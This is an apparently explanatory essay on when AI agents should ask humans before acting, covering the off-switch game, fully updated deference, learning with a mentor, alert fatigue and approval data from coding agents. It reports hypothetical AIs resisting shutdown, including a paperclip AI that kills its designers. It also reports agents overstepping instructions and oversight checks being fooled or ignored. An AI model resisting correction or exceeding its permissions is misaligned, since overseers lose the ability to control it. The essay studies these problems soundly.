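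The agent may be able to look some of that up. A robot with access to the family's messages could search them for "freezer". But the Encyclopedia warns that although a search engine can instantly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, somebody first has to realise that bananas and mandolins are what matter. Still, a robot could make a habit of searching for the name of anything it is about to switch off, move or throw away, without needing to know why. That would find a message that said "Gran's soup is in the freezer, please don't touch it", but it would miss "I can't bring myself to eat the last of her minestrone", which doesn't mention the freezer.

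## Does an answer settle the matter or raise new questions?

Suppose the robot finds the message about the soup and asks whether it may still switch off the freezer. The father says, "Yes, but save anything that matters to us." The robot then has to work out which things matter. If it asks, he may tell it to use its common sense.

Rogero argues in his post on intent alignment that an answer in ordinary language is another instruction, with ambiguities of its own. The AI can resolve them by its own judgment, which asking was supposed to avoid, or it can ask again and get another answer to interpret. Eventually it has to stop asking and act, and it has to choose a moment when it isn't gravely mistaken about what its developers want.

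### When the questions run out

Some series of questions are certain to end. If a request has 16 possible readings, all on a fixed list, and each yes-or-no question divides the remaining readings evenly, four true answers reduce the list to eight, four, two and then one. A plain yes or no can't add a new reading to the list.

There is no such guarantee in free conversation, where the regress ends only if answers remove ambiguity faster than they add it. If each answer still rules out half of the readings but has an even chance of containing a new vague word that doubles the number left, the robot needs eight questions on average. If every answer contains such a word, the number of readings never falls and the robot never finishes.

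The robot has some control over whether an answer settles the matter, because narrow questions get clearer answers. "What matters to you?" tends to get a vague answer, while "May I let this tub of soup thaw?" tends to get a yes or a no about something both the robot and its principal can see. But the robot learns nothing about the birthday cake on the shelf below from a "no" about the soup.

The robot can also stop asking if every remaining reading supports the same action. For example, once it decides to leave the freezer on, it doesn't need to learn whether the cake matters. If the readings support different actions, it has to weigh the value of another answer against the burden of asking.

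Herd defended a limited form of intent alignment in reply to Rogero. He agreed that following people's *long-term* intent is close to incoherent, because people have few long-term intentions. But someone who gives an instruction usually has something in mind at the time, and an AI can ask what it is. The father knows whether he wants the soup saved. He may have no idea what he wants the robot to preserve for his great-grandchildren, and if so, more questions won't uncover an existing intention.

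Rogero answered that even a clear intention has to reach the AI through some channel, and a disgruntled programmer might take over that channel. An AI that obeys the programmer isn't following its developers' intent. To detect the takeover, it would need another way of knowing what its developers want, which they may find harder to inspect than a list of instructions.

### What an answer is evidence of

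Armstrong thinks the problem starts earlier, because even a plain "no" needs interpreting. The father might say no because he would hate to lose the soup, because he misheard, or because his wife is listening. To infer his values from his words, the AI needs a theory of how human minds turn values into words. Armstrong argues that no amount of observation alone can supply this theory.

His argument rests on a mathematical result. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a *reward function* and a *planner*. The reward function specifies how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner turns those values into behaviour, with all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

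Armstrong and Mindermann give the AI a generous start by assuming that it already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Even so, it can explain the behaviour in absurd ways:

- The person values nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and plans perfectly.
- The person hates everything they do, and the planner always picks the worst option.

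When several theories fit the facts equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can generate the planner and the reward function. They prove that in any reasonable programming language, the three absurd explanations are among the simplest that fit, because a program can build each of them from the behaviour with very little extra code. Armstrong explained in a short talk that the simplest theories tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational", which implies that every decision anybody ever made was the best one available.

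They also prove that you can't tell what a person wants from its exact opposite by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour. If you reverse every value in the correct explanation and replace the planner with one that pursues low values instead of high ones, the new explanation predicts the same behaviour, and its program is hardly any longer.

Their example is a poker player who calls a bet with a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. She may want her opponent's money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the winning pair. The two aims are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

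The theorem still applies if the AI asks her, because what she would say is part of her behaviour too. She would say "I want the money" if she wanted it, but she might also say it to hide a crush. People can often tell the difference because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and their result implies that an AI can't learn them from observation alone.

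Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complicated than the absurd ones. A critic on LessWrong objected that the sensible explanation might be the simplest way to generate the behaviour. The critic added that similar reasoning would stop physicists from using Occam's razor to separate the laws of nature from the initial state of the universe, since somebody could always propose a "law" that just lists everything that happens. Armstrong replied that even if the critic were right, simplicity still couldn't distinguish the sensible explanation from its reverse, a point that doesn't depend on the unproven claim.

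However, an AI could reject the reversed explanation with one modest assumption, such as that people's choices are more often good for them than bad. So the theorem shows that an AI needs something besides data, but not that it needs much. Armstrong accepted that an AI can be aligned without knowing all of human values, if it starts with enough "structural assumptions" to deduce the values it needs. This is a much weaker requirement than the one in the collapse argument. He and Shah disagreed about whether a system of asking could supply those assumptions, and Armstrong suspected that asking works best when the AI is already well aligned.

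### An alien among the humans

Shah knew of the Occam's razor result but still thought that Alice, a human who wants to help an alien, could learn how its mind works. Armstrong responded in *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*. He distinguished a strong claim, that Alice would fail even with infinite time and perfect rationality, from a weaker one, that she would fail in any reasonable time even with plenty of data. He then made Alice an alien who studies humans.

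Alien Alice notices that people talk differently depending on whether they are in public or in private, and whether they are emotional or calm. Her own species is sincere in public and under strong emotion, so she assumes humans are too. She finds plenty of evidence for this. For example, people praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but they also go out of their way to serve them, so she concludes that the praise is sincere.

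You might take her aside and calmly explain her mistake. She would politely agree and then ignore you, because she "knows" that calm, private statements mean nothing. You might not notice for a long time that you hadn't convinced her. If you then tried an emotional speech in public, it would sound contrived, and other people would be shouting different things. She would correctly decide that emotional speeches are insincere when people have planned them calmly in private, which would make her misunderstanding harder to correct.

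One commenter was surprised by the alien's confidence and would have expected her to be too uncertain to act. Armstrong answered that by then she might predict human behaviour better than humans can, so she would have little reason to doubt her theory. Another commenter suggested that she look for facts people had a motive to lie about, and check whether their public or private statements were more often true. That is a sensible experiment, though being truthful about facts isn't quite the same as being sincere about values.

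A third commenter pointed out that an AI's designers have to give it some examples labelled good or bad anyway, and that these would probably teach it which kind of speech to trust. This seems to be the best reply to the story. Alien Alice goes wrong because she interprets every answer through her own theory, but a designer can choose part of an AI's theory. Armstrong was left unsure whether the problem was solvable. He said a few key assumptions and a lot of observation might be enough, but warned that an AI might need stronger assumptions than people expect.

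### Why a confident agent stops asking

An agent that understands answers perfectly may still see no point in getting one. *The Off-Switch Game* shows when this happens. Let U be the value of the robot's proposed action, which the human knows and the robot doesn't. If the robot defers, a rational human allows the action only when U is positive, so the result is worth U or 0, whichever is greater. If it doesn't defer, it has to go by the average value of U. Writing E for an average over the robot's beliefs:

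gain from deferring = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is the value-of-information formula again, with the human's decision as the answer. The gain is positive whenever the robot believes the action could be either good or bad, and zero once it is certain of U. The formula depends only on the robot's beliefs, so the gain is zero even if the robot is certain but wrong.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell in which an AI assistant decides whether to book its user an expensive hotel. In each row of the table, the assistant considers every value in the range equally likely. The last column gives the share of misleading answers above which the assistant does better to book without asking. Neth discusses the first two ranges and calculates the 1.2%. The other figures follow from the same arithmetic.

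| Possible value of the hotel | Value of booking now | Value of deferring | Gain from deferring | Misleading answers it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.005 | 0.01% |
| Exactly 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | None |

An answer may mislead because the communication channel is noisy, the user is lying, or the user is deceiving themselves. As the assistant grows more confident, it takes less doubt about the answer to make it stop deferring.

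Neth also points out that an assistant can hear an answer without obeying it. Suppose 2% of answers are misleading and the assistant in the second row hears "no". It now puts the chance that the user dislikes the hotel at 84%. It still books the room, because it expects to lose only 5 if the user dislikes the hotel and to gain 45 if they don't. The assistant therefore has no reason to avoid asking, but it books the room whatever the answer.

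If an AI's starting beliefs are accurate, it is reasonable for it to act without deferring. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But deference was attractive mainly because it would protect people when the AI's beliefs about their values were wrong. Neth argues that designers now have to get those beliefs right, which may be as hard as writing down the values. He imagines an AI with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI is confident enough that people will accept this, it goes ahead without asking.

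*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) finds much the same trade-off when several agents interact. An agent is more willing to ask the human if it is uncertain and thinks the human is close to rational. Designers can't solve the problem by making an agent as uncertain as possible, because the agent then couldn't tell which actions are worth proposing. *The Off-Switch Game* shows that an agent that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

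### Fully updated deference

Good answers reduce an agent's uncertainty, so it gradually loses its reason to ask. This is harmless if the agent ends up with the right values. Yudkowsky's objection, the problem of *fully updated deference*, is that an agent could learn everything it can from people and still end up with the wrong values.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It doesn't know the colour, so its designers argue that it should let them switch it off and pursue their own goals, which will probably involve a lot of that colour. The AI asks what the colue is, they tell it red, and it kills them all and makes red paperclips. It was uncertain about human preferences and needed a true answer, but its only question was about the colour,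 so answering it couldn't correct the AI's goal.

The AI in the story stays on, learns whatever it can from people, and then acts on the result, an option that the simple off-switch game leaves out. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges this gap and suggests that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Yudkowsky adds that the AI stops investigating when more evidence is no longer worth the effort, even if it is still uncertain. If it can foresee that moment, it has a reason to resist being switched off now.

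Designers might try to prevent this by making the AI believe that it can never learn the right goal from people. But if nothing people do is evidence about the right goal, the AI has no reason to think they would pursue it better than the AI would, and so no reason to defer to them.

Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, replied that the paperclip story depends on an AI that strangely began by giving zero probability to every goal except a few kinds of paperclips. He said a sensible design would start with a broad range of possible human preferences and narrow it gradually, while acting cautiously, asking permission and continuing to observe. He also argued that if the AI's final picture of human preferences were only 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, far more than they would achieve by themselves.

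If an AI assigns zero probability to the correct theory of what people want, no number of answers will change that, but answers can raise even a very small probability. Suppose the AI starts with odds of a million to one against the correct theory, and each answer is ten times as likely if that theory is true as if it is false. After six answers the odds are even, and after nine they are a thousand to one in favour.

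Yudkowsky doubted that anybody could write down a starting point that avoids the problem. For any learning rule people currently know how to state, he expected the AI's final estimate to be so far from true human values that acting on it would destroy everything people care about. Russell's 99.9% figure doesn't answer this, because it depends on a small error about values causing only a small loss. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, leaving one attribute out of the AI's objective can cause an unlimited loss.

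Astral Codex Ten concluded that the two men disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong picture of human values that nobody can correct. Russell's reply requires the AI to take a very wide range of possible values seriously. That is much less than knowing which are correct, but more than the strong claim allows.

### Deferring without doubt

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon rebuild the off-switch game so that the robot learns from the human's stated preferences. They prove that if the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will remain under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the human wants. This supports Russell's approach, although the result gives a necessary condition, not a guarantee.

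Benavoli and colleagues also describe how a badly designed question can weaken the robot's reason to defer. Someone who has to choose between two options they can't compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow. This looks irrational to the robot, which gives it less reason to defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want robots to allow for people who can't say which option is better. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that if some human values can't be compared, there is no true ranking of outcomes for an AI to discover. An AI that is unsure which ranking a person has may still assume that they have one.

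Another response to fully updated deference is to stop relying on the robot's uncertainty about human preferences. Benavoli and colleagues propose that an instruction to shut down should have *lexical priority* over the robot's task, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh disobedience. This requires a mathematics in which some values are infinitely larger than others, because in ordinary arithmetic a big enough gain can outweigh any penalty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also uses a small set of fixed objectives to prove that an agent will accept correction in a version of the off-switch game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that this proof doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about anybody's preferences.

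*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) draws a related distinction between a mandate, which sets out what an agent is permitted to do, and a preference the agent has inferred. If the hotel assistant needs a mandate to book, a "no" means it doesn't have one, however likely it is that the user misspoke.

An agent that is sure of its goal can also have practical reasons to keep people involved. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a capable agent will see the human power to override it purely as a threat to its goal if it has no doubts about either the goal or its own competence. If it thinks people might catch its mistakes, the override is useful to it. A robot could know exactly how much the family loves the soup and still benefit from hearing that the freezer has a faulty switch.

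But a rule that makes an agent obey "stop" doesn't make it ask anything. A robot with such a rule would turn the freezer back on as soon as the father told it to, but if it was sure that nobody wanted the soup, it wouldn't have mentioned the soup to him. Its designers could make a confident robot ask by requiring it to get permission for certain changes however sure it is of the answer, as Zhang and colleagues do with unknown features. The family would then have to answer many questions whose answers the robot already knew.

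## How many questions would it take, and what would they cost people?

A family that had to approve every change its robot made would soon tire of the questions. They would put up with them only if the robot asked rarely once it had learned more, and it would have to stay safe in the meantime. Whether it can do both depends on how much it can infer about new cases from each answer.

### A mentor and a chain of risks

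Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that acts over many rounds. In each round it sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, which here means any harm that nobody can repair, such as a serious medical error. The agent tries to maximise the product of these chances:

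chance of avoiding catastrophe = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Here μ₁ is the chance of getting safely through the first round, and T is the number of rounds. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has a 37% chance of getting safely through 1,000 rounds and a 0.0045% chance of getting through 10,000. Most learning theory measures an agent's average performance, which would look excellent in this case.

The agent never observes the chances of avoiding catastrophe, so it learns about danger only by asking. Its *regret* is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks to approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

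The agent can ask fewer questions only if answers carry over from one situation to another. The model therefore includes an assumption called *local generalisation*, which is that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as asking again. The extra risk is at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is a fixed number.

### The agent that has to keep asking

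This assumption isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent's rate of asking falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the highest possible value. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

To see why, suppose a single number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, the agent has two possible actions, and L is 1. Suppose also that the range is divided into 10,000 equal slices, and that in each slice one action is safe and the other is risky. The risky action's risk is zero at the edges of the slice and rises to 0.005% in the middle. Which action is safe varies arbitrarily from slice to slice, so an answer about one slice reveals nothing about its neighbours.

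If the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds, at least 9,000 slices remain unexplored. It has to guess in about 90% of rounds, and half of its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess has, on average, only a 0.0025% chance of causing a catastrophe, but after 450,000 of them the agent's chance of having avoided one is about 1 in 77,000.

This agent could have avoided failure by asking once in every slice, which would have taken questions in only 1% of rounds. But for any rate of asking that falls to zero, there is a possible world with more slices than the agent has questions, yet few enough slices that its wrong guesses still add up.

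### When questions can become rare

The second theorem assumes that the mentor's behaviour has a pattern. For example, the mentor of a self-driving car might brake whenever an obstacle is nearer than a certain distance. The agent doesn't know the distance, but it knows the rule has this form, and each answer narrows the distance down.

In general, the agent must know a class of rules that includes the mentor's, and the class must be simple enough to learn. A finite *VC dimension* is enough if the situations arise with some randomness. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations that rules in the class can label in every possible combination. It is 1 for the braking rules, because no such rule brakes for a far obstacle and ignores a near one. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the theorem requires the class to be simple by a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension.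 Local generalisation must hold in both cases.

Under these conditions, the agent's regret and its rate of asking both approach zero. Plaut and colleagues prove this with an algorithm that works roughly as follows:

1. Give each candidate rule a weight, and pick one at random in proportion to the weights.
2. See which action that rule recommends in the current situation.
3. Find the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor took that action. If it isn't similar enough, ask the mentor and copy the answer.
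4. Otherwise, take the recommended action.
5. Every so often, ask at random, and reduce the weight of the rules that predicted the wrong answer.

The weights keep the number of mistakes small, and the similarity check limits how bad each mistake can be.

The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor learns to be almost exactly as reckless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe at a job, it may be better not to use the agent for that job.

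In that model the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. The sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), also gives the agent a job to do and lets its actions change, possibly permanently, which situations come next. The paper illustrates the difficulty with an agent that must choose between two untried actions. One leads to Heaven, where rewards are high forever, and the other to Hell. An agent that learns only by trying things can't tell which is which, but the mentor can show it.

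Earlier guarantees for worlds like this required a finite number of situations, so that the agent could eventually ask about every one. The new proof allows infinitely many situations and uses the same kind of similarity check. Under conditions like those above, the agent's average shortfall from the mentor and its rate of asking both approach zero.

The share of rounds with a question may fall very slowly. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on that share shrinks like 1 divided by the (2n + 2)th root of T, the number of rounds. The table leaves out the other factors in the bound, so it shows only how fast the bound shrinks.

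| Numbers that describe a situation (n) | Share after a million rounds | Share after a billion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 18% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

With ten numbers, the share would reach 1% after 10⁴⁴ rounds. This is an upper bound, and a good agent might need far fewer questions, but Plaut and colleagues admit that for large n the total is "only barely sublinear", meaning it grows almost as fast as the number of rounds. This is because the agent starts with no knowledge and has to cover the whole space of situations with questions. They expect that examples to learn from beforehand would help a great deal. That concession favors the middle claim, that an agent needs some knowledge to begin with, over the strong claim that it needs none.

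### What counts as a similar situation?

The similarity check has an agent ask whenever a situation is unfamiliar. This seems to let the agent notice danger without knowing anything about values, but it still needs a way to measure familiarity. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two X-rays, one showing a 3 mm spot and the other a 3.1 mm spot. If all else is equal, the two patients probably have similar risks of cancer, so an answer about one applies to the other. But if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size would treat two very different cases as nearly the same. Plaut and colleagues reply that a more nuanced description would show that the cases are *not* similar.

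This makes the assumption easier to satisfy, but it also shows that the measure of similarity has to include knowledge of which differences matter. Somebody who knew nothing about cancer would have no reason to place the two X-rays far apart, and the household robot needs the same kind of knowledge about people. A freezer full of peas is physically very similar to a freezer full of peas and one tub of soup, and the robot will ask about the second only if its measure treats them as different. If its description of the world leaves out the soup, the distance between the two freezers is zero. Local generalisation is then false, and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

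Plaut and colleagues have a partial answer. The agent only needs a detector for unfamiliar situations. It doesn't need to know the value of L or which description of the world makes the assumption true. They consider such a detector easier to build than a full description, but their proof requires it to measure distances perfectly, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how to build one that does.

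A designer who knew little about human values could include every detail the robot can sense and make L very large. The robot would then count both the soup and the angle of the peas as differences. It would also have to ask more questions, because more details mean a larger n, and a larger L means that it can treat only very close matches as familiar. If L doubles, the robot must halve the distance at which it asks to keep the same safety bound. The part of the bound on questions that covers unfamiliar situations then grows by a factor of 2ⁿ, which is 1,024 when n is 10.

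So the measure of similarity doesn't have to include everything people care about, but the more it leaves out, the more questions the robot has to ask. A robot that has a good sense of which differences matter can ask about a few of them, while one that doesn't has to ask about nearly everything or miss something important, like the soup.

### Acting, asking or waiting

Unlike real people, the mentor in these models answers the millionth question as carefully as the first. *Query burden* is the time and attention people spend answering an agent's questions, together with the resulting decline in how carefully they answer.

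Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, showed how to include the first two in an agent's decisions. Horvitz worked at Microsoft on LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It could wait, ask whether the user wanted help, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz gave each option one value if the user wanted help and another if they didn't. The program picked the option with the highest average value, so it waited when the probability was low, acted when it was high, and asked in between.

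Suppose opening the calendar is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0 if they don't, and waiting is worth the reverse. The two thresholds then depend on how much a question disturbs the user:

| User | Value of asking if help is wanted | Value of asking if it isn't | Wait below | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.9 | 0.8 | 18% | 89% |
| Busy | 0.7 | 0.6 | 36% | 67% |
| Very busy | 0.5 | 0.4 | 50% | 50% |

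The program asks a free user over a wide range of probabilities and a busy one over a narrower range. It never asks a very busy user, because guessing is always at least as good. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action also does more harm when somebody is concentrating, which would raise the threshold for acting.

Timing affects the burden too. Horvitz found that people wanted more time with a longer message before they accepted help, so LookOut waited before offering it. If the user ignored its question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It also avoided some questions by doing less, such as showing the whole week when it couldn't determine which day a message referred to.

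When LookOut guessed wrong, it only opened a calendar window. If an unwanted action were worth −100 instead of 0, the program would ask a user who wasn't busy unless it was 99.9% sure the action was wanted. An agent that follows this rule where mistakes are serious will ask constantly, and its calculation leaves out how these questions affect the care people take in answering later ones.

### The alerts that doctors dismiss

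Hospitals have long experience with software that prompts doctors too often. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn that the drug interacts badly with another, and the doctor can change the prescription or override the warning. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a review of earlier studies, found that prescribers override most of these alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites override rates above 90% for medication alerts. It also cites reductions of up to 81% in medication errors in hospitals with such systems, so alerts can be useful. But after enough false alarms, clinicians override alerts out of habit and miss the true ones too.

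Clinicians seem to pay less attention to each alert when they receive more of them. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a finding that clinicians' acceptance falls by about 30% with every additional alert during a patient's visit. If each fall is 30% of what remains, five extra alerts reduce acceptance to about 17% of its starting level. The paper also cites a 10% drop in acceptance when the number of repeated alerts rises by 5%.

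Doctors may stop responding to alerts because they have too much to process, or because they have seen the same alert too many times. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested these as separate hypotheses using health records. The difference matters for designing an agent, because an overloaded person needs fewer questions of any kind, while a desensitised one needs fewer repeats of the same question.

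Timing matters here, as it did for LookOut. In the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians typically described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart. One said they open a chart with a very specific goal, and the alert is about something else.

Not every override is careless, though. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process the drugs. Clinicians accepted 63% of the alerts overall, 96% when the patient had no record of taking such a drug before, and 40% when there was a record. They may have reasoned that a patient who had taken the drug safely could take it again. An override rate doesn't separate decisions like that, whether right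 or wrong, from alerts dismissed without thought.

### Approving without reading

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. These rates alone don't show that users were careless, since a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the actions were fine.

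Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session swapped the text of one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop may have another cause, such as fast clickers reaching their fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. And Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most of the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

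Even with these reservations, the experiment shows how asking more can make an agent less safe. Suppose a session has 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and users catch dangerous commands at the rates the testers did. If an agent asks about 720 actions, including all ten dangerous ones, its user stops fewer than one of the ten on average. If it asks about only 40 and overlooks two of the dangerous ones, its user stops 17% of the other eight, or about 1.4.

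Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts. An agent that asked rarely would avoid the further decline from fatigue, but it would also have to make the danger clear when it asked.

Experienced users let Claude Code run without approvals more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

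Anthropic concludes that these users still provide oversight, but now watch and step in instead of approving each step. That is plausible, although experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Watching works well in software, where people can usually undo a bad change, but it would not have saved the soup, because nobody would have seen it thawing.

The agent also stopped on its own, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. It offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and clarified a vague request in 13%, but sought approval for an action in only 11%. Most of these questions needed information from the user, so they are harder to answer without thinking than a request to click "approve".

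### Fewer questions, or better ones

One remedy is to batch questions so that the user reviews a whole plan at once. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan contains more to object to than a single command, so attention doesn't explain the whole gap, but the rejections show that users don't approve everything by habit. A plan also describes what the agent is trying to do, which is easier to judge than a line of code.

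Batching questions has two drawbacks. An agent often discovers a danger only halfway through a task, after the user has approved the plan. A batch may also contain more questions than necessary, because the answer to one can make others pointless. In Zhang and colleagues' example of two plans that share a change, a batch would contain three questions, while a robot that asked one at a time needed 1.7 on average.

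Standing permissions save people from answering the same question repeatedly. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that users of its coding agent can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. This works if the type is narrow, such as running a program that tidies the layout of code. But people who are tired of prompts choose broad types. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which amounts to allowing almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

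A standing permission relies on future actions resembling the approved one in the ways that matter, so it depends on the same judgment of similarity as Plaut and colleagues' agent. A rule that allows every Python program allows one that deletes a database as well as one that adds up a column of figures. Automating this judgment is also hard. Anthropic tested an early version of an automated check on 52 real cases where the agent had gone too far, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

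An agent could also save its questions for actions that can't be undone. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues stress in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* that dialogue lets users correct misunderstandings before an agent takes such actions. They appear to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, Claude classified only 0.8% as apparently irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked before each irreversible action would ask 80 questions for every 10,000 actions.

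Data from hospitals that rank their alerts by severity provide some support for this approach. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates* compares a site that ranked its drug-interaction alerts with one that didn't. Doctors accepted 29% of alerts at the second most serious level at the site with ranking and 11% at the other, probably because fewer alerts interrupted them. At the most serious level they accepted 100% and 34%, but the site with ranking blocked those prescriptions outright. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54%, and reminders stopped 1%. Ranking therefore shifts the risk to whoever assigns the ranks, because people will ignore almost anything labelled a reminder.

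Irreversibility is also a poor guide to what matters. Sending a customer a routine email is irreversible, and so is eating the peas. A robot that asked about every irreversible step would be tiresome, and to ask only about the important ones, it would need to know which those were. An agent can also misjudge what it can undo. Anthropic describes a common failure in which an agent believes it is working on a private test copy when other people are using the same data.

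The most effective way to reduce the number of questions so far has been to give most of them to another AI. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for Codex, its coding agent. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted area where Codex may work freely, much as Zhang and colleagues' robot was free to change certain features. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but a separate agent reviewed them instead, approving 713 and refusing seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user about the other three.

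This is close to the pseudo-genie that Christiano proposed in 2016, which mostly predicts what a human would say and only occasionally asks. Both protect people only as well as they predict what those people would object to. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people have misled it into approving commands, and that it doesn't check actions inside the restricted area, even harmful ones. But the user gets three questions instead of 720, each about an action that the reviewer has refused and for which the agent has found no alternative.

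## Can people answer questions about consequences they have never faced?

Someone who gets three questions instead of 720 has time to think about each one, but some questions stay hard however long people think. Armstrong, with help from Rebecca Gorman, imagined an AI that can perform whole brain emulation and asks its principal whether it should. This hypothetical technology copies a person's brain into a computer and runs it there. Emulated people wouldn't have to die, and most suffering might end too. But if the copies were imperfect, people's personalities might change radically, or something might subtly manipulate them. They might also lose their memories and have to look up their past in stored pictures and videos.

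An honest principal could be unable to give a good answer for three reasons. They may not understand what the AI is proposing. They may understand it but have no way to tell how they would feel about living like that. Or they may have no settled view about whether ending death would be worth such changes.

### What patients understand

Doctors often deal with failures of understanding, because they need a patient's *informed consent* before an operation or a clinical trial. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) describes five parts of informed consent. The patient must be free from pressure, be capable of making the decision, get all the relevant information, understand how it applies to them, and then decide.

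Somebody has to judge which information is relevant, and the UK Supreme Court set out how in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which meant a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor didn't routinely tell diabetic women about this risk, believing that grave harm to the baby was very unlikely, that women who knew would choose a caesarean, and that a caesarean was not in their interest. Complications during the birth left Montgomery's son with serious disabilities.

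The court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risk. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. Doctors can't determine which risks are material from percentages alone, so they have to talk with the patient.

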